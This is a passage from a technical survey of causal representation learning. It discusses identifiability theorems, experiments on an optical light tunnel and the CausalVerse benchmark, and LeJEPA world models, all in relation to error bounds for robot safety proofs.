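A camera does not mix load and sag linearly, so the inverse covariance of its pixels has no simple structure. Buchholz and colleagues compare log-densities instead. The Jacobian term is the same in every data set, so it cancels in the difference, just as it does in the proof for auxiliary variables. If the means do not change, what remains is

log p_k(x) − log p₀(x) = c − ½ zᵀ(Θ_k − Θ₀)z,

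where z = g⁻¹(x) and c is a constant. For the more varied loads, the right-hand side is 0.375z₁² − 0.69. The nonlinear mixing has changed where each state appears among the images, but the rank-one matrix is still there.

Any rival model that fits the data must reproduce this difference for every image. If the intervention in the rival model acts on a variable ẑ₁ that has no causes, then ẑ₁² must equal a quadratic function of the true variables, up to a constant. This function can't be z₁² + z₂², for example, because ẑ₁ would then have constant absolute value on each circle around the origin. It couldn't change sign along a circle, or from one circle to the next, without a jump, but a normal variable with mean zero takes both signs. Only the square of a linear combination avoids this problem, so ẑ₁ must be linear in the true variables.

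The proof continues in causal order. For the jack, the difference in log-densities is 0.125z₁² − 0.5z₁z₂. Once we know that ẑ₁ is linear, we can solve the rival's version of this equation for ẑ₂ by completing the square or, if ẑ₂² does not appear, by dividing by the linear part. The solution is also linear, so the unknown nonlinear mixing reduces to an unknown matrix, and the rank argument completes the proof.

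Buchholz and colleagues assume that the latent model is linear with normal noise and that the mixing function is smooth and injective. One intervention per variable is then enough to identify the state up to an invertible matrix, even if they are all pure noise interventions. If all the interventions are perfect, only the order and scale of the variables remain unknown. The learner needs to know which data set is passive, but not which variable each intervention targets.

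Their counterexamples show how much depends on the details:

- **Fixed values.** Holding each of two independent variables at zero in turn is not enough. These experiments produce data only on the two axes, so a rival model can be correct near the axes and scramble the regions between them.
- **Other noise distributions.** With uniform noise, even perfect interventions on both variables can fail to show whether one affects the other.
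- **Too few interventions.** For d variables, d − 2 interventions do not even identify the state up to a matrix. With two variables and no intervention, the twist from nonlinear ICA is a false solution.

The counterexample with fixed values matters for experimental design because locking a joint in place is often easier than moving it at random. Kartik Ahuja and others proved in 2023 that one do-intervention per variable can be enough, but their result assumes polynomial mixing. Buchholz and colleagues warn that such a result is of little use when the true mixing is only nearly polynomial, because polynomials, like piecewise affine functions, can approximate a false solution.

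To learn the variables in practice, they train a network to distinguish each interventional data set from the passive one. The last layer has the quadratic form given above, so the best classifier must represent the latent variables. On rendered images of moving balls whose coordinates influenced one another, this method reached an MCC of 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten. An ordinary variational autoencoder scored between 0.19 and 0.31. With ten balls, the graphs had roughly 40 arrows, and the learned versions had about 11 errors, counting a reversed arrow as two. The researchers set the number of arrows in the learned graphs to the expected number in the simulation, which nobody would know for a real system.

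The interventions in these tests also shifted the means. Without shifts, training often ends in a poor solution, although the theorem still applies. When Buchholz and colleagues copied Squires and colleagues' linear test, the neural encoder had an MCC of 0.05, while a linear encoder trained the same way reached 0.90.

### Arbitrary causal mechanisms

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumptions of linearity and normal noise but require more interventions, with two different perfect ones on every latent variable. The learner must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same variable, for example because the same apparatus produced both at different settings, but it need not know which variable that is.

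Suppose the jack gives the sag a normal distribution with mean 0 in one data set and mean 1 in another, with variance 1 in both. When we divide the second density by the first, the Jacobian and the factor for the load cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is z₂ − ½, which depends only on the sag. In a rival model, the same ratio can depend only on the variable labeled as the target, so that variable determines the sag. Repeating this for each pair of data sets recovers every latent variable up to order and a separate distortion of each, without any passive data.

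The theorem assumes that the number of latent variables is known, that the mixing is smooth and invertible, that every state has positive density, and that the ratio within each pair always rises or always falls with the target variable. It also assumes *faithfulness*, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the influences are random, but engineers design controllers to cancel disturbances. If a controller compensated perfectly for the load, load and sag would be independent in the data even though load affects sag.

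For two latent variables, passive data and one perfect intervention on each are enough to recover them, under a further condition that excludes fine-tuning between the original and the changed mechanisms. Without this condition, the intervention on the load might act on a rival model's version of the sag, and vice versa. In simulations with 50 different systems, the model with the correct graph and targets usually gave held-out data the highest likelihood, and only this model recovered the variables. The simulated mechanisms were linear with normal noise, so the results provide little evidence about the more general systems that the theorem allows.

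Since the scale of each variable remains unknown, a recovered model can't predict how many millimetres the arm will sag, and checking a sag limit in millimetres still requires some direct measurements. The model can still determine how strongly one variable influences another, using a measure that doesn't depend on units. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cut the arrow between the two variables, feed the effect an independent copy of the cause, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. For load and sag this is 0.11 nats in any units, whereas the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if the numbers that express the load double.

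### When nobody can change one variable at a time

One objection is that interventions on a single latent variable are rare. Squires and colleagues suggest an application in biology, where the latent state is the condition of a cell and each intervention is a drug. They do not expect every drug to change only one mechanism, and propose keeping those that do. The theorems also require an intervention on every latent variable, which is difficult in machines because some of these variables are faults that nobody wants to cause.

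The single-target assumption can be tested. In the linear model, an intervention on two variables replaces two squared terms and can change the inverse covariance by a matrix of rank four. With three or more latent variables, a rank above two shows that the assumption is false, and Squires and colleagues base a statistical test on such implications. A low rank does not show that the learner has found the right variables, because a pure noise intervention also passes the rank test.

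*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows do-interventions on several variables at once, with linear mixing. Its basic idea is that the true variables are constant in more experiments than mixtures of them are. For example, suppose one experiment fixes the load and the sag, a second fixes the sag and the motor temperature, and a third fixes the load and the temperature. Each true variable is constant in two experiments, for a total of six constants. If a learner replaced the load with the sum of load and sag, this sum would be constant only in the first experiment, and the total would drop to five. A learner that maximizes the number of constants therefore rejects the mixture.

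Yuhang Liu and others (2022, journal version 2026) let all the strengths in a linear latent model vary across environments. They use the theory of auxiliary variables, so the environments have to be diverse but need not isolate a single mechanism. Squires and colleagues calculate that, when each intervention targets a single variable, this approach needs two interventions per variable and a graph with no more arrows than variables.

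*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) allows more latent variables than observed ones. It replaces the covariance with higher-order statistics, which carry no information if all the variables are normal. One perfect intervention per latent variable again identifies the parameters. But linear mixing is not injective when latent variables outnumber observed ones, so a monitor with a correct model still cannot compute the present state from a single reading.

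| Result | Latent model | Mixing | Interventions | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear, injective | One perfect per variable | Order and scale |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear, injective | One soft per variable, not pure noise | Direct arrows between known ancestors and descendants; how much of its ancestors each variable contains |
| Leyes Carreno and colleagues | Linear | Linear, possibly fewer sensors than latent variables | One perfect per variable | Order and scale of the parameters; the state behind a single reading |
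| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | Smooth, injective | One perfect per variable | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, normal noise | Smooth, injective | One per variable, not pure noise | An invertible matrix, but the ancestor order is known |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth mechanisms, two variables | Smooth, invertible | One perfect per variable, not fine-tuned | Order and separate distortions |
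| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth mechanisms | Smooth, invertible | Two perfect per variable, in known pairs | Order and separate distortions |

All the results in the table, except the last and the one by Leyes Carreno and colleagues, also use a passive data set. None of these theorems bounds the error when an assumption holds only approximately, and Buchholz and colleagues leave robustness and sample size to future work.

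### When an action counts as an intervention

A robot changes its own state at every step, so its logs may already contain the necessary interventions. A command is a single-variable intervention if it changes the mechanism of one latent variable and leaves the other mechanisms and the camera unchanged. Most motor commands add something to the current state, such as extra speed, rather than overriding it, which resembles the uninformative mean shift in the static model.

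Such shifts are more useful in sequences. In the static model, shifting the noise in the sag reveals only z₂ − 0.5z₁. Suppose instead that the sag depends on the load one frame earlier. The learner can then compare two commands from the same earlier frame. The earlier load is the same for both, so the difference in log-densities depends only on the new sag. This works if the variables affect one another only from one frame to the next.

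Assuming that each command targets one variable also rules out rotated models that changes in mean alone would allow. If one command shifts the shoulder by 3 and another shifts the elbow by 3, then in a model with axes rotated by 45°, each command has to shift both variables by 2.12. A learner that favors few targets per command rejects this model. Sébastien Lachapelle and others developed this principle in 2022 and called it *mechanism sparsity*. Recent work on Gaussian world models studies how much the commands must vary and bounds the error when they vary too little.

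The reason for a command also matters. Suppose half the parts are heavy, a heavy part makes the arm sag by 5 mm, a light part causes no sag, and the arm's speed doesn't affect the sag. A human operator moves the arm slowly with 90% of the heavy parts and 10% of the light ones.

| Command | Share of heavy parts in the logs | Average sag in the logs | Average sag if commands are random |
|---|---|---|---|
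| Slow | 90% | 4.5 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Fast | 10% | 0.5 mm | 2.5 mm |

In the logs the load is a *confounder*, a common cause of the command and the outcome. Sorting the logs by command can still help to recover the latent variables. The distribution of the load differs between slow and fast movements, while the effect of load on sag stays the same, just as it would after an intervention on the load. The theorems rely only on comparisons between distributions, so if their other assumptions hold, the learner may recover load and sag correctly. But it would wrongly conclude that moving slowly makes parts heavier, and a planner with this model would speed up to lighten the load.

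If the operator slows down on seeing the arm sag, we may not be able to recover even the variables. Sorting by command then changes both the distribution of the load and the relation between load and sag, so no single mechanism explains the difference.

Random commands remove both problems. In principle, a small share is enough if the logs record which commands were random. But random commands are least acceptable near a hazard, where a safety proof depends most on modeling the effects of actions correctly.

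### Learning from sequences

CITRIS, which Phillip Lippe and others introduced in 2022, learns from videos labelled with the variables that were intervened on at each step. A latent variable may have several dimensions, and the method recovers the part that the interventions affect. For example, if an experimenter only moves an object sideways, the learned variable for its sideways position may not include its height. The original theorem excludes *instantaneous effects*, in which one variable influences another within a single frame. A successor, iCITRIS, allows them if the interventions cut each targeted variable off from its causes within the frame.

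BISCUIT, from the same group in 2023, does not require known intervention targets. It assumes that each latent variable has two modes, depending on whether the robot is interacting with it, and that the robot's action and the previous state determine the mode. An action may affect several variables at once, as long as the pattern of interactions for one variable does not determine the pattern for another. These assumptions fit a robot that presses buttons and opens doors better than one whose motors push continuously on everything.

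Other methods use no interventions. IDOL (2025) allows instantaneous effects but assumes that the latent variables influence one another sparsely. CaRiNG (2024) uses past frames to recover state that the current frame does not show, such as speed. An engineer can make commands random but can't make the unknown system satisfy these methods' assumptions.

Sandilya and colleagues (October 2026) use the commands as their auxiliary variable, so one command may influence many latent variables. The noise in different variables must be independent given the command, and the variables must not affect each other instantaneously. Two joints that push on each other within a single frame would violate the second condition.

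Their paper also proves that the learned variables have the same lagged causal graph as the true ones if the method recovers each variable separately. One can then read the graph from derivatives, because the noise inferred for a variable changes with another variable's previous value only if an arrow connects them. If the method recovers mixtures of the variables instead, the graph can change. Suppose that position p becomes p + 0.04v in the next frame and speed v stays the same apart from noise, so that the only arrow between them runs from speed to position. In the coordinates q₁ = p + v and q₂ = p − v, the next values are 1.02q₁ − 0.02q₂ and 0.02q₁ + 0.98q₂, so each coordinate appears to influence the other.

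On videos of a simulated two-legged robot given explicit movement commands, the frozen diffusion features with a contrastive map reached an R² of 1.000, while IDOL, CaRiNG and an earlier temporal method reached only 0.32 to 0.38. But the older iVAE also reached 1.000, with nearly the same MCC (0.626 against 0.628) and a slightly less accurate graph, so the advantage over the temporal methods may come mainly from the auxiliary variable. The diffusion model adds the ability to generate video, and Sandilya and colleagues do not claim that its features are generally better for recovering states.

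They also tested whether the learned dynamics predict the effect of changing a command. They simulated 100 pairs of runs, starting both runs in each pair from the same state. One run received a new velocity command and the other a command of zero, and they followed both for one second. For a command to move backward, the learned model predicted the right direction and general course of the response but underestimated its size. It followed the simulator more closely for a sideways command. A model trained on the true physical state usually tracked the initial response better, so some of the error comes from the representation.

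This comes closer to testing interventional equivalence than a score such as R², because the simulator supplies the outcome of both commands from the same state. But it covers only two kinds of command, with sizes inside the range seen in training, and the commands don't respond to the robot's state during a run. The predictions also pass through a readout that translates the learned representation into physical quantities, which are known only because the simulator provides them.

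## A test of causal representation learning on an optical bench

Most of the tests described so far used simulators, which may satisfy a method's assumptions more closely than a real machine would. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead tested three methods on a physical apparatus whose true state they knew because they set it themselves.

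### The light tunnel

The apparatus is the *light tunnel* from *The Causal Chambers* (2024), a long chamber with a lamp at one end. The light passes through two polarizing filters on rotating frames and reaches a camera. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs in the lamp and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. These five inputs are the latent state. Other sensors measure the light at three positions, the current the lamp draws, and the angle of each filter.

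Several things make this an easy test. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of each colour, except in the overexposed centre of the image. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where the constant β₀ accounts for light that leaks through even when the filters are crossed. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so settings of 10° and 40° dim the light exactly as much as 20° and 50°. However, reflections from the frames form a halo at the edge of the image that shows where each filter stands. The mixing function is therefore injective.

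To check that the images contain enough information about the inputs, Gamella and colleagues trained a small network with the correct inputs as labels. After training on 5,000 images, it predicted the inputs for 500 new images with an R² of 0.976. The methods under test are not given these labels, so it would be unfair to expect them to match this score.

The tunnel's lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, which interacts with the camera in a complex way, and the camera adds its own measurement noise. The filter angles change the relative strength of these two effects, so the noise depends on the state. To test whether this noise matters, Gamella and colleagues trained a second network on 108,900 photographs to generate noise-free images from the five inputs. They then ran every method on both real and simulated data.

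### Learning from interventions

The first method, the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, trains a network to distinguish data collected under interventions from data collected without them. The computer drew the five inputs from a linear causal model with normally distributed noise. Gamella and colleagues collected 10,000 images without interventions and another 10,000 for an intervention on each input, for a total of 60,000.

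On the simulated images, the method reached an average MCC of 0.891 and a graph error (SHD) of 2.0. On the real images, the MCC fell to 0.285 and the graph error rose to 7.6. None of the 54 combinations of training settings tried raised the average recovery score on the real images above 0.36.

Five training runs on the real images gave very different graphs, a warning sign that an engineer could notice without knowing the true graph. But all five runs on the simulated images had a graph error of 2.0, so those graphs were all wrong too. Because the researchers fixed the number of arrows at its true value, each graph had either one reversed arrow, or one missing arrow and one extra arrow.

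Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise. Buchholz and colleagues' theory allows noise only if it is independent of the state and added to the image. The tunnel's noise does not meet these conditions, and the software assumes no noise. The explanation is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out fine detail in the halo, and this difference could explain the drop too. Averaging many photographs taken at the same setting would remove most of the noise and keep the halo, which would show whether the noise or the halo's fine detail causes the drop.

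### Do the interventions fit the theorem?

Gamella and colleagues write that each intervention shifts the mean of its target. For an input with causes, such a shift would be a pure noise intervention. The two stronger theorems of Buchholz and colleagues exclude these interventions, so only recovery up to an invertible matrix would be guaranteed.

The load and sag of the robot arm show what could go wrong. If an intervention shifts the noise in the sag by η, the log-odds of interventional against passive data are

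η(z₂ − 0.5z₁) − η²/2.

A classifier therefore needs only the noise term z₂ − 0.5z₁. The last layer of the contrastive network is designed for perfect interventions. For this intervention it can use a linear term in only one learned variable, so it can produce these log-odds if that variable is the noise term but not if it is the sag. A learner that returned the load and the noise term would miss the arrow between load and sag but still have an MCC of 0.95 with them. The score of 0.891 on simulated images therefore does not prove that the method found the causal variables.

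However, the interventions may not have been pure shifts. *CIDER-FM* (2026), which uses sensor readings from the same data set, describes them as "randomized assignments to individual commands". If these assignments ignored each input's usual causes, they were perfect interventions and the strongest theorem applies. The small graph error on simulated images fits this description better, because under pure shifts the data would not favour the true graph. Gamella and colleagues have published their collection procedures, which should settle the question.

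In either case, the type of intervention was the same for real and simulated images, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But if the interventions were pure shifts, the theory guarantees recovery only up to a matrix, and linear R² would be a fairer score than MCC.

### Several views of the same state

Dingling Yao and others published the second method in 2024. It uses *views*, which are sets of measurements that depend on different parts of the state. The method trains an encoder for each view and rewards agreement between their outputs. If each view is a smooth invertible function of its own inputs, the theory guarantees that the method recovers the inputs two views share as a block, up to an invertible map.

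Gamella and colleagues pooled the 60,000 observations and paired the camera images, which depend on all five inputs, with three other views. They also specified for the method which learned variables the views should share.

| View paired with the images | Shared inputs | Is this view injective? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp current and first two light sensors | Red, green and blue | Not fully | Mostly recovered |
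| First angle sensor | θ₁ | Yes | Not recovered |
| Second angle sensor | θ₂ | Yes | Not recovered |

The method succeeded only where the data violated one of its assumptions. The image encoder did not learn the angles, although the encoders for the angle sensors worked well. The sensors are unlikely to be the cause, because their readings are almost a linear function of the angles. The same image encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels, so it had enough capacity. Noise does not explain the failures either, because the results on simulated data were about the same. Gamella and colleagues speculate after the fact that colours are easier to learn because the camera stores them in separate channels.

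Even the success with colours is partial. In a search over training settings, the learned block predicted red, green and blue with R² values of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, but it also predicted θ₂ with an R² of about 0.6. Because the causal model correlated the colours with the angles, we can't tell from this score whether the block contains information about θ₂ beyond what the colours imply.

### Sequences with labelled interventions

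The third method, CITRIS, needs a record of each intervention's target. Gamella and colleagues programmed the tunnel to run for 100,000 steps. The red brightness and the first filter wandered at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second filter turned toward the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. In 70% of steps, the computer also picked one input at random and set it to a random value.

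CITRIS assigns a group of learned variables to each input. Ideally, each group predicts its own input with an R² of 1 and the others with an R² of 0. The average R² for a group's own input was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones. The highest R² for a wrong input was 0.62 on real images and 0.64 on simulated ones. Doubling the training time did not help, nor did giving the model the correct number of latent variables or fixing in advance which variables represented which input. A network trained with labels on this data set reached an R² of 0.914.

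Gamella and colleagues omitted the original procedure's step of using the true state to choose among trained models because they considered it unrealistic. Nothing in the scores calculated during training suggested that this step would have improved the result. They could not determine why CITRIS failed and suggest trying a simpler task with only the three colours.

### Wrong assumptions, poor training or too little data

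A method can fail because an assumption is false, because training misses the best solution or because there is too little data, and each problem needs a different remedy.

When the true state is known, one can tell these cases apart by taking an encoder trained with labels, which nearly recovers that state, and evaluating it with the method's own training objective. If it scores better on new data than the encoder the method found, training missed a better solution. If it scores no better even with plentiful data, the objective does not favour the true state, which points to a false assumption. Repeating the comparison with more images shows how much of the problem comes from limited data.

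Gamella and colleagues rely on less direct evidence. Because the contrastive method worked on simulated images, they conclude that the real mixing function violates the method's assumptions. But they suggest this causes failure because noise makes interventions hard to detect statistically, which is partly a shortage of data. Buchholz and colleagues used 25,000 rendered images per intervention in their tests, compared with 10,000 here. More photographs would help if the noise only makes the right solution harder to find, but not if it makes a wrong solution fit better.

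For the other two methods, Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of false assumptions and poor optimization, and they can't rule out the network architecture or the sample size. For the filter angles, the evidence points mainly to training, since the method failed even on simulated data and the same encoder succeeded when trained with labels.

Some failures clearly had nothing to do with identifiability. The contrastive method stopped working when the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean. In theory, a nonzero mean makes no difference, because the mixing function can absorb a constant shift of the latent variables. Preprocessing and network design also drastically affected some of the methods. Few methods had public, documented and tested code, which limited what could be tested. To guard against their own mistakes, Gamella and colleagues first reproduced experiments from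 the original papers and asked the developers of two of the methods for help.

They also note that a computer generates the relations between the tunnel's inputs, so the experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not whether real causes follow, say, a linear model. They consider only failure informative, because a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but success here would not guarantee success elsewhere. The inference from failure is reasonable for methods meant for general use, but only one method from each family was tested, so the results don't show that every related method would fail.

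Later work has used the tunnel mostly for other purposes, and no method appears to have recovered all five inputs from its images without labels. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) learns the reverse mapping, from known inputs to images. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the images for regression under changing conditions. *EML-CD* (2026) infers only the graph, from six measured tunnel variables. Its most accurate version found two of the six arrows and no false ones, so learning the structure can be difficult even when all the variables are measured.

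### CausalVerse

The tunnel has real noise but only five inputs. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses detailed simulations with many variables but no sensor noise. Its 24 scenes show people in rooms, moving objects, robots and traffic, and most have between 3 and about 100 causal variables. The benchmark contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The number of video frames is given as more than 300 million in the paper's main text but as 3 million in its abstract.

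On three scenes with still images, Chen and colleagues compared four methods with a network trained on labels.

| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods retained most of the information about the state but did not separate the variables, partly because the contrastive and multiview methods aim to recover only blocks of variables. The "sufficient change" method aims to recover separate variables from differences between environments, but its theory requires more environments than the four in the data. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of one scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. They also found that wrong environment labels did more harm than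 too few environments, lowering the method's R² to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

Five methods for video did no better at separating variables. On a scene of falling objects and a robot scene, their MCC was between 0.17 and 0.25 and their R² between 0.49 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues did not adjust these scenes to satisfy each method's assumptions, so the low scores do not contradict the theorems. An engineer who chooses a method without checking its assumptions might expect similar scores.

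### Better theory or better engineering

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that identifiability theory needs a firmer empirical basis. They discuss *self-supervised learning*, in which a network trains on unlabelled data, for example by learning to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. One theorem shows that SimCLR, a popular method of this kind, recovers the latent variables if they are spread evenly over a sphere and the alterations disturb them equally in every direction. But SimCLR depends on heavy cropping, which disturbs them unequally.

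They call for theory that starts from realistic models of how data arise and that covers finite data, limited training time, and the effects of network architecture and initialization. For example, we can't tell from current theory whether a larger data set helps because of its size or its variety, and identifiability depends on variety. They name the proposed programme "singular identifiability theory". So far it consists of research questions, not theorems.

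Gamella and colleagues see a different bottleneck. They consider the theory quite advanced and ask for robust, reproducible implementations, tested on data that a method's developers did not generate. The failure on the filter angles supports their view, since it occurred even though the relevant assumptions held. The contrastive method's trouble with noise gives some support to Reizinger and colleagues, because the method's theory does not cover noise that depends on the state.

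A safety proof also needs a bound on the error in the learned state, which better engineering alone can't provide. If a specification limits the angle of a filter, the proof has to include a limit on how far the learned angle can be from the true one after, say, 10,000 images. Reizinger and colleagues find that identifiability theory has almost no results for finite samples.

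## World models with Gaussian latent states and actions

Two theorems from 2026 make some progress towards the error bounds that a safety proof needs. They bound the average error in the learned state when training stops short of the optimum, and they apply to a kind of world model that engineers already train on video and use for control. But they assume that the latent state has a normal (Gaussian) distribution and changes linearly.

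### Predicting the next representation

A model that predicts every pixel of the next frame uses much of its capacity on shadows and textures that are irrelevant to how an arm moves. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, instead predicts the encoder's output for the next frame. But this prediction becomes trivial if the encoder gives the same output for every image, a failure called *collapse*.

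Randall Balestriero and LeCun designed LeJEPA (2025) to prevent collapse. It adds a penalty that pushes the encoder's outputs, pooled over all images, towards a standard normal distribution, in which every output has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. The basic version has no separate predictor and trains the encoder to give two neighbouring frames similar outputs.

Let z and z′ be the true states in the two frames, and let τ be the map from the true state to the learned one. Training then aims to

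minimise E‖τ(z′) − τ(z)‖², subject to τ(z) having a standard normal distribution.

Since the constraint fixes the variances, this amounts to maximising the correlation between each output's values in the two frames. The objective therefore favours the features of the image that change most slowly.

### Why the optimum is a rotation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study this objective in a world with N independent standard normal latent variables that change according to

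z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η.

Here η is fresh standard normal noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values in the two frames. The encoder must be able to invert the unknown mixing function and must have exactly N outputs. Under these assumptions, the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and τ reaches this minimum only if τ(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The learned state then follows the same transition law as the true one. Unlike many results in nonlinear ICA, the theorem does not require τ to be smooth or even continuous.

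The proof splits each output into *Hermite polynomials* of the true state. For a single variable, the first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and they are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. Moving to the next frame shrinks each polynomial by a power of ρ. For the quadratic one,

E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1).

A polynomial of degree k therefore has correlation ρᵏ between frames. The following values are for ρ = 0.9.

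| Degree | Examples | Correlation between frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁, z₂ | 0.9 |
| 2 | z₁² − 1, z₁z₂ | 0.81 |
| 3 | z₁³ − 3z₁ | 0.729 |

Polynomials of different degrees are also uncorrelated across frames, so an output's correlation is the average of these values, weighted by the share of its variance at each degree. An output whose variance is 90% linear and 10% quadratic has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation below 0.9, so every output is linear at the optimum. The outputs must also have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with each other, so the linear map is a rotation or reflection.

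Comparing frames over time can rule out the twist that defeats nonlinear ICA. The twist satisfies the constraint, but the correlation of its outputs between frames is only 0.42. With two latent variables, this gives a loss of 2.33, compared with a minimum of 0.4.

Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They entered some standard results as axioms, including the facts about Hermite polynomials, so Lean checked the steps connecting these results but not the results themselves.

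### Living with the rotation

Neither the loss nor the constraint changes when the outputs rotate, so this training cannot determine the individual axes. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner still finds the same actions in the learned state as in the true one if its costs depend only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance to a goal. They assume that the transition model rotates along with the state. A cost on the elbow alone depends on the choice of axes, so an engineer who tries to impose one by penalising the first learned coordinate is penalising an unknown mixture of the joints.

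The axes can sometimes be found after training. If the correlation between successive frames is 0.95 for the shoulder and 0.92 for the elbow, the covariance between successive learned states is Q diag(0.95, 0.92) Qᵀ. Its eigenvectors give the two joints, up to order and sign. *DSReg* also aims for recovery up to order and sign, and trains without reconstructing the images.

Larger differences in speed can lead the learner to drop a variable. Suppose the elbow's correlation is only 0.85. The square of the shoulder angle then has a higher correlation, 0.95² = 0.90, so the learner can lower its loss by using its second output for that square instead of the elbow. Klindt and colleagues observed such replacements in simulation. To avoid them, the fastest variable must change at most twice as fast as the slowest, where speed is the rate at which the correlation decays.

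### Why other distributions fail

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds in which the latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and move by a function of their current value plus noise that does not depend on that value. If every optimal encoder with uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs is linear, then the latent variables must be normally distributed.

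The proof treats the motion as continuous in time. If a variable has density p and diffuses at rate K, the expected rate of change of a feature φ is Kφ″ + K(log p)′φ′. For the slowest feature this equals −λφ for some positive λ. If that feature is z itself, then φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1, so

K(log p)′(z) = −λz, and therefore log p(z) = −λz²/(2K) + constant.

This is the logarithm of a normal density.

For other distributions, the slowest feature of each variable is a monotonic distortion of it. For example, if a joint's angle z wanders evenly between mechanical stops at −1 and 1, its slowest feature is proportional to sin(πz/2). This feature has a linear R² of 0.986 with the true angle, but it barely responds near the stops. Moving the joint from 0 to 0.1 changes sin(πz/2) by 0.156, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 changes it by 0.012. A safety limit close to a stop would therefore lie where the learned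 state is least informative.

This example constrains only the mean and covariance of the outputs. Requiring fully normal outputs, as LeJEPA does, can't restore linearity either, because a rotation of non-normal variables is not normal.

The converse shows that the latent variables must be normal, but normality alone is not sufficient. Suppose that a variable z changes sign whenever it lies between −1 and 1, before the usual shrinking and noise. Its distribution remains normal, but with ρ = 0.9 its correlation between frames falls to 0.54, while that of z² − 1 stays at 0.81. Training then favours z² − 1, which has the same value for z and −z. Klindt and colleagues credit Siddharth Ancha with pointing out this kind of exception, and note that it can't arise from motion that is continuous in time with constant noise.

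### When training stops short of the optimum

The theorem has an approximate version. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum (adjusted for the total variance of the outputs), and let ε measure how far the outputs' covariance matrix is from the identity. Then some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖τ(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Shifting one unit of variance from linear to nonlinear features raises the loss by at least 2ρ − 2ρ² = 2ρ(1 − ρ), so D limits the nonlinear part. The squared term limits how far the linear part can be from a rotation. For the feature that is 90% linear, the loss is 0.218 instead of 0.2, so δ = 0.018 and D = 0.1, which equals the feature's quadratic share. The bound on the error is 0.11, and the true error is 0.103.

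A verifier could not use this bound directly, because it limits only the average error over all states. The bound allows an average squared error of 0.11 to come from errors of 3.3 standard deviations in 1% of states and none elsewhere, and that 1% could include every state near the safety limit.

Calculating δ also requires ρ, the correlation of the true state, which researchers know in a simulation but engineers usually don't. Estimating ρ from the learned outputs would not help, because δ would then be zero even for a badly distorted encoder.

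### From simulated variables to a simulated arm

Klindt and colleagues first tested the theorem on data that satisfy its assumptions, with between 2 and 4,096 latent variables. Linear R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. It dropped to 0.66 at 4,096 because training estimated the outputs' covariance from batches of 256 samples. Increasing the batch size to 1,024 raised it to 0.9994.

The test was favourable in other ways too. The encoder had the same architecture as the inverse of the mixing function, and every training step used fresh samples. A linear regression on the raw observations explained about three quarters of the variance in the latent variables, so the mixing was only moderately nonlinear.

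A second test varied the shape of the latent distribution from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform. Recovery was best when the distribution was normal, consistent with the converse. LeJEPA's full normality penalty was more robust to heavy tails than a penalty on the covariance alone.

The most informative test used Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. The encoder's input was 64 × 64 pixel images. In one condition, the researchers drew pairs of poses from the random process in the theorem. In the other, they took pairs of frames, 1 to 64 steps apart, from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm.

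| Training pairs | R² for the learned variables, predicted from the joint angles | R² for the shoulder, predicted from the learned variables | R² for the wrist, predicted from the learned variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random poses, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 (both joints together) | 0.95 (both joints together) |
| Policy, 2 steps apart | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Policy, 8 steps apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
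| Policy, 32 steps apart | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

With policy data, the R² in the second column never exceeded 0.50. The other two columns show better results. At a gap of eight steps, a linear readout explained nearly 80% of the variance in each joint, even though much of the variation in the learned variables was not linear in the joint angles.

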